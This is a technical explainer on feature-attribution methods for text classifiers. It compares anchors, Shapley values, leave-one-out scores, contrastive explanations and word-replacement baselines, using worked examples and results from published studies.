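The hand-written classifier labels "Not bad, good food" positive because the text contains "good" and because it contains both "not" and "bad". We can calculate each method's result exactly for such a short text, so sampling error can't explain why the results differ.

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Which words keep the label positive whatever else we delete | "good" |
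| Shapley values | How much each word changes the output, averaged over all orders | "good" 2/3, "not" 1/6, "bad" 1/6, "food" 0 |
| Leave-one-out | How much the output drops when we delete one word | 0 for every word |
| Smallest reversing deletions | Which words we must delete together to get a negative label | "good" and "not", or "good" and "bad" |

All four results for the word "not" are correct: it is missing from the anchor, has a small Shapley value, has a leave-one-out score of zero, and belongs to one of the two reversing pairs. These results conflict only if we treat them all as answers to the vague question of which words matter.

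### Sufficient sets and contrastive explanations determine each other

The anchor and the reversing deletions look unrelated, but one can be worked out from the other if we have the complete lists. This takes two strict definitions. For a text $x$ and a fixed collection of permitted perturbations $z$:

- A set of words $S$ is sufficient if $f(z) = f(x)$ for every $z$ that keeps $S$. It is a minimal sufficient set if we can't drop any word from it.
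- A set of words $C$ can reverse the prediction if $f(z) \neq f(x)$ for some $z$ that keeps every word outside $C$. It is a contrastive explanation if we can't drop any word from it.

If we allow only word deletions, "Not bad, good food" has two minimal sufficient sets, {good} and {not, bad}. Its contrastive explanations are {good, not} and {good, bad}.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive explanations determine each other. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one word with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the example, the sufficient sets are {good} and {not, bad}. A set that shares a word with both needs "good" and either "not" or "bad", which gives the contrastive explanations {good, not} and {good, bad}. A set that shares a word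 with both of these needs either "good" or both "not" and "bad", which gives the two sufficient sets again.

A sufficient set must share at least one word with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could reverse the label by changing only the words in some contrastive explanation while keeping the whole sufficient set in place, so the set would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares a word with every contrastive explanation is sufficient, because keeping it in place blocks at least one of the changes that each reversal needs. Ignatiev and colleagues derive their theorem from a 1987 result by Reiter about finding the faulty parts of a system.

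The theorem explains the zeros in the leave-one-out row. As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, a single word can reverse the label exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. No word belongs to both {good} and {not, bad}, so no single deletion reverses the label. The theorem also implies that a word occurs in some minimal sufficient set if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation, as Marques-Silva (2022) shows in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, and "food" occurs in neither list.

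An anchor reports only one sufficient set, but a real model's prediction can have many. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the minimal ones for models made of small decision trees on six tabular datasets. The average prediction had fewer than two minimal sufficient sets on one dataset and 59 on another. Two correct methods could therefore easily return different sets. Marques-Silva regards disagreements between explanation methods in general as a choice between valid sets of this kind. That explains a disagreement between "good" and "not, bad", but it doesn't cover Shapley values, which aren't a sufficient set.

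### The earlier theorem about all inputs

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a similar but separate theorem about explanations that hold for every input, rather than for one particular text. They define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a label, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different label. Their theorem is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature.

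The hand-written rule always classifies a text as positive if "good" is present, or if "not" and "bad" are both present. It always classifies a text as negative if "good" and "not" are both absent, or if "good" and "bad" are both absent. Each positive condition contradicts each negative one, as the theorem requires.

These lists resemble the ones for "Not bad, good food" but differ from the ones for "good food", where {good} is the only minimal sufficient set and the only contrastive explanation. The lists for all inputs still include "not" and "bad" because they describe the whole rule. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) note in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the 2019 result doesn't readily apply to explanations of single predictions.

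The 2019 paper describes how to get from explanations to adversarial examples by finding the counterexample closest to a given input and filling in all the other features from that input. In a test on a handwritten digit 5, the researchers let only 20 pixels change and listed every explanation. Each of the 20 pixels was enough on its own to keep the network's prediction at 5. The only counterexample turned all 20 pixels white, and the network labeled the result 6. This works like the "or" spam filter, but with 20 pixels instead of two words, so leave-one-out would give each pixel a score of zero for the label.

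### Why an attack can succeed without touching the anchor

Anchors have a precision threshold of 0.95, so they allow exceptions. An attack that uses the same perturbations can therefore succeed without changing any anchor word, which would be impossible if anchors were strictly sufficient. Suppose an anchor leaves 16 words free. There are 65,536 ways to delete some, all or none of them, and if each is equally likely, up to 3,276 of the resulting texts can have a different label. The anchor search draws perturbations at random and will rarely draw these exceptions if they are few, while an attack searches for them and needs to find only one.

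When a text repeats "very", the anchor can be "good" alone, even if the classifier also requires "very". Deleting every "very" then reverses the label, although the anchor is still in the text.

Exceptions also break the duality for a more technical reason. Adding words to a strictly sufficient set never stops it from being sufficient, but adding words to an anchor can lower its precision. In the linear example with "great", "nice" and "slow", fixing "nice" gave a precision of 0.75, while fixing "nice" and "slow" gives 0.5. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, restore the duality by measuring a joint probability instead. They accept a set $S$ if

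$$P\big(f(z) \neq f(x) \text{ and } z \text{ keeps } S\big) \le \delta.$$

Adding a word to a set never raises this probability, so a set that passes the test still passes when it grows. Izza and colleagues prove that the sets that pass have an exact counterpart in sets of words whose change alters the label with a joint probability above $\delta$.

The new measure makes the duality exact but loosens the meaning of "enough". In the running example, if each word stays with probability 1/2 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the set {not, food} qualifies, because the probability that a perturbation keeps both words and gets a negative label is only 1/16. Yet the set's precision is just 0.75, and "food" has no effect on the classifier. The joint probability is low mainly because few perturbations keep both words.

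Izza and colleagues also ran the Anchors software on decision trees for five tabular datasets, with its usual precision threshold of 0.95. They measured an average precision of 96.4 percent on the best dataset and 23.1 percent on the worst. They define precision over all combinations of feature values, each equally likely, whereas Anchors draws its own sample, so part of the gap between the threshold and the measured precision probably comes from the different perturbation distributions.

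### What one successful attack implies

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) connects contrastive explanations to attacks by proving that a set of $k$ features can reverse a prediction exactly when there is an adversarial example that changes those $k$ features. Its definition of an adversarial example does not depend on what a human reader would think, so it covers every counterfactual, including "bad food".

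The words that an attack changes therefore always contain a contrastive explanation, though they may include unnecessary words too. "Not poor, fine food" gives {good, bad}, and "Hardly bad, fine food" gives {good, not}. The smallest sets that share a word with both are {good} and {not, bad}, which are the two sufficient sets. From {good, bad} alone, we would get {good} and {bad}, but "bad" is not enough for a positive label. An attack that never replaces stop words would lead to this error because it would never change "not".

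A single attack still supports the weaker conclusion that every strictly sufficient set must include at least one of the words the attack changed, as long as the definition of sufficiency allows the same replacements.

The result also depends on how many changes we permit. Huang and Marques-Silva define both kinds of explanation within a maximum distance of the input and prove that the duality holds at every distance. If we permit only one deletion from "Not bad, good food", no change reverses the label, so even the empty set of words is sufficient. If we permit two, we get the same sets as before. Leave-one-out finds nothing because it deletes only one word at a time, while the anchor method finds "good" because its perturbations delete half of the free words on average.

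Their algorithm uses an attack to find a sufficient set:

1. Start with every word fixed.
2. Free one word and search for an attack that changes only free words.
3. If the search finds one, fix the word again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat for each remaining word, then return the fixed ones.

If we free "not" and "bad" before "good", the algorithm returns {good}. If we free "good" first, it returns {not, bad}. Both answers are correct, and the order in which the algorithm considers the words determines which one it returns. The search in step 2 must find an attack whenever one exists, which TextFooler and similar programs can't guarantee. A missed attack would make the returned set too small.

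The duality also requires that any other label count as a reversal, according to the 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. It does not apply when someone asks why a news story was labeled "World" rather than "Sports" in particular.

### Two correct explanations of one review

The methods also disagree when a model returns a score instead of a label. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

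The classifier gives the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7. The minimal sufficient set is {nice}, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The classifier gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9, and even the ranking changes. The leave-one-out scores in the table follow from the same rule.

| Word | In the minimal sufficient set? | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
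|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | Yes | 0.417 | 0.2 |
| "nice" | No | 0.367 | 0 |
| "very" | Yes | 0.116 | 0.2 |

"Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although the model would return 0.9 without it. Its Shapley value is high because "nice" raises the score by 0.7 whenever "good" is absent. "Very" has no effect unless "good" is present, and then it adds only 0.2 or 0.3.

Camburu and colleagues argue that both explanations are correct. A sufficient set shows which words are crucial in the full review, and Shapley values show each word's average contribution across fragments of the review. They object to studies that score both kinds of method against a single list of "true" words, which is unfair when the methods have different targets. They also mention a user study by Lundberg and Lee that might suggest people see only one correct answer, since all the participants divided the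 credit for the maximum of three numbers as Shapley values do. However, Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee report neither the number of participants nor their instructions.

Each kind of explanation can also leave out something important. Another of their models adds up the opinions in a beer review and limits the total to 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the model returns 1, and the minimal sufficient set is {amazing, appearance}. The good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so the set omits both. The Shapley values include them, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", but they don't show that the two opinions cancel, which a reader with both explanations could work out.

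A minimal sufficient set can also be an artifact of removing words. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", a model that rates only the taste should rely on the first "amazing". If we blank that word out, the model matches the second "amazing" to the taste, so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient set. Shapley values work better here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

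Camburu and colleagues' argument is convincing because these models are too simple for a hidden mechanism to explain the disagreement. However, the argument doesn't settle which explanation a particular user needs.

### The logical objection to Shapley values

Some logicians argue that Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly, because an irrelevant feature can get a larger value than a relevant one. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports that efficient algorithms can check relevance when a classifier is given as a truth table, but a truth table for the deletions from a twenty-word text would have more than a million rows.

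Suppose a classifier returns "negative" if a text contains "bad" without both "hardly" and "ever", and "positive" otherwise. It labels "Hardly ever bad" positive. The only minimal sufficient set for this prediction is {hardly, ever}, so "bad" is irrelevant. A second classifier has the same rule but also returns "negative" if a text contains "hardly" without "ever". Its only minimal sufficient set for the same text is also {hardly, ever}.

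| Word | Relevant? | Shapley value, first classifier | Shapley value, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hardly" | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| "ever" | Yes | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | No | −2/3 | −1/2 |

The values add up to zero because both classifiers also label the empty text positive. In both cases, the irrelevant word has the largest absolute score or ties for it.

There is a good argument for giving "bad" a negative Shapley value. In the first classifier, "hardly" and "ever" are needed for the positive label only because "bad" is present. Without "bad", the label stays positive whatever else we delete. The negative score correctly describes evidence that the other words had to outweigh, which a reader who saw only {hardly, ever} would miss. "Bad" is irrelevant only in the logicians' sense that it never helps to guarantee the label.

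The Shapley value of zero for "hardly" is harder to defend. The word is necessary, because deleting it leaves "ever bad", which the second classifier labels negative. Its value is zero because adding "hardly" makes the text negative in two of the six orders and positive in another two, and these changes cancel out in the average. The value is accurate, but many users would take it to mean that the word has no effect. Checking the leave-one-out score, which is 1, would correct that mistake.

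Rules constructed as examples can't show how often this happens in trained models. Ignatiev and colleagues offer some evidence from 100 images of real and fake handwritten digits. They compared the pixels in the shortest contrastive explanations with an equal number of pixels that SHAP ranked highest. The two lists shared 40 percent of their pixels on average, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. The lists therefore overlapped much more than chance would predict, but most of the pixels in them still differed.

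### When the methods must agree

Anchors, Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and attacks must all identify the same word if the label depends on that one word in every permitted perturbation. The anchor search may still add unnecessary words, but it can't omit that word unless repetition or a confident prediction hides its effect.

The three methods agree more broadly for rules where adding words never takes the label away, such as the hand-written rule for positive texts. If we list every minimal sufficient set and every contrastive explanation, and calculate the Shapley values exactly, then the words in the sets, the words in the explanations and the words with positive Shapley values are the same. A word in a minimal sufficient set must change the label when it joins the rest of that set, so its Shapley value is positive. Conversely, a word that changes the label when it joins some fragment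 must belong to a minimal sufficient set within the enlarged fragment.

For "Not bad, good food", all three lists contain "good", "not" and "bad". Most of the disagreement in the opening table comes from showing only part of these lists. The anchor omits the second sufficient set, and an attack usually stops after one reversal. "Hardly ever bad" falls outside this guarantee because adding "bad" can turn a positive text negative.

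### Reporting necessity and sufficiency together

Even when the methods agree on the words, a single score for each word can hide how the words work together, as it did for the two spam filters. Suppose a mirrored version of the hand-written rule returns "positive" only if a text contains "good" and at least one of "not" and "bad". For "Not bad, good food", its minimal sufficient sets are {good, not} and {good, bad}, and its contrastive explanations are {good} and {not, bad}. These two lists are swapped compared with the original rule, but the Shapley values are still 2/3 for "good", 1/6 each for "not" and "bad", and 0 for "food". The values match because Shapley values average over all orders in which the words can be added, and the word that makes the text positive under one rule also does so under the other when the order is reversed.

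This ambiguity is a strong argument for reporting necessity and sufficiency as separate scores, as Balkır and colleagues do. If we delete words instead of replacing them, a word's sufficiency is its precision as an anchor, and its necessity is the share of perturbations without the word that get a different label. If each other word stays with probability 1/2, the scores are:

| Word | Original rule: sufficiency | Original rule: necessity | Mirrored rule: sufficiency | Mirrored rule: necessity |
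|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "food" | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The two scores distinguish the rules, since "good" is always enough under the original rule and always needed under the mirrored one. In the simplified version of LIME, a word's weight is the sum of its two scores minus 1. For "good", this is 0.75 under both rules, so the weight alone doesn't distinguish them.

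Separate scores also need careful reading. "Food" has a sufficiency of 0.625 under the original rule only because 62.5 percent of all perturbations are positive, so users need that figure for comparison. "Good" has a necessity of 0.75 even though deleting it alone never changes the label, because the perturbations often delete "not" or "bad" as well. Scores for single words also don't show that "not" and "bad" work as a pair. Scored together under the original rule, they have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.5, so the pair is always enough for a positive label but isn't always needed.

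## How much does the answer depend on what replaces a removed word?

The scores for "Not bad, good food" come from deleting words. The hand-written classifier handles the resulting fragments easily because it only checks whether three words are present. Gaps, odd grammar and placeholders can also affect a neural network's output, so the same method can give a word different scores depending on how we remove it.

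### Five ways to remove a word

Suppose we want to know how much "good" matters in "Not bad, good food". We could remove it in any of these ways:

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Not bad, food" | The effect of a shorter text with new neighboring words |
| Unknown token | A placeholder for a word outside the vocabulary | The effect of a word the classifier doesn't know |
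| Mask token | A placeholder for a hidden word | The effect of hiding the word, if the classifier has learned what the placeholder means |
| Zero vector | An embedding made of zeros | The effect of an input that no real text produces |
| Language model | "Not bad, cheap food" or "Not bad, great food" | The effect of another word that fits the context |

Deletion doesn't always produce a broken text. Deleting "not" from "not good food" leaves "good food", which is perfectly ordinary but means something else.

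The zero vector and the mask token can also serve as baselines for Integrated Gradients. In Koenen and Wright's simulated data, one yes/no feature, similar to a word that is present or absent, occurs in 40 percent of cases and adds 1 to the outcome. When the feature is present, it contributes 1 compared with a baseline of zero and 0.6 compared with its average of 0.4. When it is absent, it contributes 0 compared with the zero baseline and −0.4 compared with the average.

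### How a substitute changes an anchor's precision

With neutral replacements, fixing "not" in "Not bad, good food" gives a precision of 0.75, the same as with deletion, because "good" and "bad" disappear together a quarter of the time.

Now suppose a language model supplies the replacement for "bad" and chooses "good" one time in five. This is plausible, since the two words fit many of the same contexts. The label then stays positive in a fifth of the cases that used to be negative:

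$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{4}{5} = 0.80.$$

The precision has risen although the classifier is the same. Fixing "bad" instead still gives 0.75, because the language model then doesn't replace it. "Not" now looks more important than "bad", even though the rule treats them alike. If the language model produced "good" four times in five, "not" would reach a precision of 0.95 and qualify as an anchor by itself.

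Lopardo and colleagues note that the released Anchors code doesn't offer the similar-word replacement described in the original paper. By default, the code replaces words with unknown tokens, but users can have BERT choose the replacements instead. When they tried BERT, they found that their results about which words enter an anchor still held.

This is reassuring for the classifiers they studied, which receive word counts and ignore unknown tokens, so replacing a word with an unknown token is the same as deleting it. A transformer processes the unknown token along with the rest of the text, so the choice of replacement could matter more. Even when the general pattern holds, the precision of individual anchors can change, as in the example above.

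### Confident predictions on nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, examined what is left of a text after removing the words that seem not to matter. Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate each word's leave-one-out score.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat for as long as the prediction stays the same.

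They also used a beam search to find the shortest possible result. They tested models that answer questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), judge sentence pairs (SNLI) and answer questions about pictures. They shortened only the question or, for sentence pairs, the second sentence.

The procedure reduced one SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained of a SQuAD question and 1.5 of an SNLI sentence.

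When people were given these reduced inputs, their F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on SNLI entailment examples fell from 76 to 28 percent. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced SQuAD question next to a randomly shortened one, people preferred the reduced version only 54 percent of the time.

Deleting every word of the question except "did" leaves the model's answer unchanged, but this is poor evidence that the model relied on "did" when given the full question. The paragraph about Tesla was still in the input, so the model may have chosen the most likely answer in it. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, which never taught the model to give low confidence on input that doesn't support any answer.

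Some odd scores, however, reflect a fault in the model rather than broken input. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", although the paragraph described two teams. The question is still fairly readable without that word, and the model's confidence hardly changed. The low score correctly showed that the model was ignoring the team's name.

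Scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one word was deleted. A heat map of the full question would not show this change.

These models predate the widespread use of transformers, so the numbers may not apply to current models. But the problem wasn't limited to one network. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81 percent of the time. They also report similar results for sentiment analysis.

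### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

A common objection to removing words is that we can't tell whether the output changed because the model lost information or because the input became out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this objection is too weak, because for a particular trained model there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the output to change.

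They argue instead that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on unfamiliar input the output may depend on arbitrary factors such as the model's random starting weights.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token turns every input into the same token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The score for "good" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models may have learned exactly the same thing about "good".

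To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy. The removed tokens were the same for every replacement method, so differences in accuracy came from the replacements. They didn't test the unknown token but added attention masking, which makes the rest of the network ignore the removed tokens.

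Attention masking and the mask token preserved accuracy best. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same data, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. The mask token may do well because it appeared in the text used to pretrain both models.

Averaging the prediction over replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising for a technique meant to produce natural text. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but it could also occur because the language model fills gaps with real words, which can be evidence for a different label. If it turns "good food" into "bad food", the text still looks normal, but the correct prediction changes too.

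### Why predictable words lose their credit

Language-model replacement has a more basic problem. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, studied input marginalization, a version of leave-one-out that replaces a word with BERT's suggestions and averages the outputs according to how likely BERT considers each one. One of the suggestions is usually the original word. If BERT gives that word probability $p$, and $\bar m$ is the average output for the other suggestions, the drop in the classifier's output is

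$$m(x) - \big[p\,m(x) + (1-p)\,\bar m\big] = (1-p)\,\big(m(x) - \bar m\big).$$

The factor $1-p$ depends on the language model, not the classifier. For the text "good food", deleting "good" changes the hand-written classifier's output from 1 to 0, so the word's leave-one-out score is 1. If a language model instead fills in the missing word, predicting "good" with probability 0.9 and neutral words otherwise, the score falls to 0.1, even though "good" is the only word the classifier uses.

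Real words are often this predictable. BERT's first choice matched the original word 49 percent of the time in film reviews, 59 percent in SNLI pairs and 65 percent in a reading test with long passages. When it matched, BERT's average probability for the word was above 0.8. Pham and colleagues conclude that the score of a typical predictable word can't exceed about 0.19. That limit applies to differences in probability, but their experiments use log-odds, which can still change considerably when a very confident prediction becomes less confident. On either scale, the score approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1.

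To test whether the scores depend on the classifier at all, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of its last layer with random ones. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for takeoff, each of those three words is almost certain given the other two, and their scores stayed near zero through three rounds of random weights. Scores that stay the same when the learned weights are replaced can't reveal much about those weights.

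The average difference was smaller than this example suggests. With random weights, 62 percent of the marginalization scores for film reviews changed sign, compared with 71 percent of ordinary leave-one-out scores. Marginalization responds to the classifier, but less than leave-one-out does.

The choice of replacement can also bias the tests that researchers use to compare methods. One common test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On SST-2, when the test deleted words, leave-one-out by deletion came first of four methods and marginalization came last. The two swapped places when the test replaced words using BERT. Each did best when the test removed words the same way it did, so a good result in such a test is weak evidence for a method.

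Pham and colleagues therefore also retrained the classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, so that it could adapt to the gaps. A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the method had found words that were more useful. Marginalization was never significantly better than deletion in this test, and it was significantly worse in one of six comparisons.

By contrast, letting BERT fill the gaps in LIME's perturbations improved LIME's results at every level of removal. When the top 30 percent of words were removed, the retrained classifiers' accuracy was 70.8 percent with BERT's replacements and 77.5 percent with ordinary LIME (lower is better). However, the new explanations were slightly less similar to the words people had highlighted.

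The likely reason is that LIME removes about half the text at once. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on the three datasets, while LIME's perturbations lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Part of the larger drop must come from lost information, not just from how strange the perturbed text is. Still, natural replacements seem most useful for methods that remove many words, including anchors, and least useful for leave-one-out.

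### Training the classifier on masked text

Another remedy is to train the model on perturbed texts, so that they are no longer unusual inputs. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to the training data, keeping its label but only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens. Many of these fragments contain no useful evidence, so the model has to learn how likely each label is given the remaining tokens.

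This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly removed the differences between replacement methods. The small loss in accuracy is worthwhile because the scores then depend much less on an arbitrary choice of replacement method.

The explanations also looked worse after retraining. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for the ones that best preserved the prediction. The ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident when it saw only the best sets than when it saw the full text, much like the model that answered "did". The retrained model was 15.4 points less confident. With sets found by the Anchors method, confidence fell by 31 points in the retrained model, compared with 12 in the ordinary one. This suggests that part of the earlier success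 came from finding fragments that pushed the model toward extreme outputs. On the other datasets, the random search preserved the prediction about as well after retraining as before.

Feng and colleagues had tried a related remedy, fine-tuning their models to be as uncertain as possible on the nonsense that input reduction produced. Accuracy on normal SQuAD questions did not fall, and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", on which the model's confidence was 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions did not have this effect. Hase and colleagues also remove words at random, so their models may handle typical gaps well but still be overconfident on fragments that a search has picked out.

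In 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs defined an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way, such as masked text. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked. The mask token therefore comes to mean "no information here", and they use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no such placeholder.

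The condition is sensible, but Integrated Gradients meets it only in part. Madsen and colleagues describe the points on the line from the mask token to the word as states the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends. Masking a word and measuring how the prediction changes would fit their definition better. Their four measures of interpretability test a separate part of the model, which links predictions to named concepts, so they don't show that the model's word scores are more accurate.

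Training on masked text also doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished commercial model, because retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words.

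## How often do the methods disagree, and which find the right words when these are known?

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four attribution methods to the same BERT classifier and one SST-2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". A gradient method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacts to famous names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

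Researchers measure how often the methods disagree by comparing them across whole datasets. To find out which method is right, they need a classifier whose important words they already know.

### LIME and Anchors on logistic models

In a logistic model, each word adds a known amount to the total, so we can rank the words in a text without any explanation method. Lopardo and Garreau used this ranking to test LIME and Anchors on reviews that the model labeled positive. If the anchor for a review $z$ had $N$ words, they compared it with the $N$ words that contributed most to the model's total, $\Lambda_N(z)$. They did the same with LIME's top $N$ words. The score for a method is the average Jaccard index over a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of reviews:

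$$\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{C}} J\big(E_N(z), \Lambda_N(z)\big),$$

where $E_N(z)$ is the set of words that the method selected.

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The gap is large, but this measure favors LIME. An anchor is supposed to be enough for the label, and words that don't contribute the most can also be enough. Suppose "superb" adds 5 to the total, "great" adds 4 and "slow" subtracts 3, and the label is positive when the total is above zero. Either "superb" or "great" keeps the label positive whatever else we delete, so both are correct one-word anchors. If the software returns "great", it scores 0 because the top word is "superb".

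A one-word anchor can only score 0 or 1, and most of the anchors seem to have scored exactly 0 or 1. On Yelp, the scores had an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.43. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, about 0.45, which would require every score to be 0 or 1.

The test also suits LIME because LIME fits a linear model and the classifier here is nearly linear. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, had already shown mathematically that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and decision trees. A score of 0.95 on a logistic model is therefore a useful check that the software works, but it's weak evidence about transformers.

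Anchors' low score is partly unfair, because the method has a different goal, but it is also low because the standard code chooses words largely arbitrarily on confident predictions. Anyone who reads an anchor as a list of the most important words will often be wrong, especially on long reviews.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

Attribution methods all give each word a score, but they disagree too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all ignored differences in the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

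Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement is a strict measure because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranks three words as "good", "not", "bad" and another as "not", "bad", "good", their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

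For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news by topic and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. They compared the top 11 words from each method, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher among the gradient methods, reaching 0.61 for plain gradients and gradient times input.

Two random rankings of 44 words would, on average, share a quarter of their top 11 words and match at only about 2 percent of positions. The two gradient methods agreed far more than that, but a user who switched from one to the other would still see about four of the eleven highlighted words change.

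Random sampling is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to settle, or many more than earlier work recommended. The number of features probably matters, because disagreement was worse for text than for tables with 7 or 20 columns. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 percent of their top features. Koenen and Wright, who studied tabular data, argue that most disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure and which baselines they use, rather than from some methods being better than others.

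### Same predictions, different explanations

A single method can highlight different words even when only the random start of training changes. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data with the same settings. The two classifiers in each pair started from the same pretrained transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and differed only in the initial random weights of the layers on top. The two gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

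Zafar and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare the top quarter of the tokens in texts on which the labels matched. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had replaced with random ones. The table averages the results over four datasets and four transformers. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and random top layers |
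|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that the two lists share about 72 percent of their tokens. If a bank retrained its complaints filter with a new random seed, more than a quarter of the words that Integrated Gradients highlights could change, even if the labels stayed the same.

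Zafar and colleagues treat this as a failure of the explanation methods, because equivalent models should get equivalent explanations. But that principle applies to models that give the same output for every possible input, and matching labels on a test set are much weaker evidence of equivalence. For example, our hand-written classifier and one that checks only for "good" both label "Not bad, good food" positive. The Shapley value of "good" is 2/3 for the first and 1 for the second, and both values are correct. Two training runs may likewise have produced classifiers that rely on different words, and the experiment can't distinguish this from instability in the explanation method.

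The last column of the table is more worrying for gradients. A trained classifier's gradient explanations resembled those of a copy with random top layers about as much as those of another trained classifier. Some resemblance is expected because the copy kept the transformer underneath. But KernelSHAP's overlap fell by more than half, which shows that an explanation can depend on what the top layers have learned. The gradient explanations may fail to reflect what those layers learned partly because Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient reverses direction.

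### Planting words that the classifier must use

To learn which explanation is right, researchers can plant a shortcut by tying a word to a label in the training data. They then know which word the classifier should rely on, but it is difficult to make sure that it does. A classifier trained on reviews that contain a planted word could still rely on the sentiment of the review.

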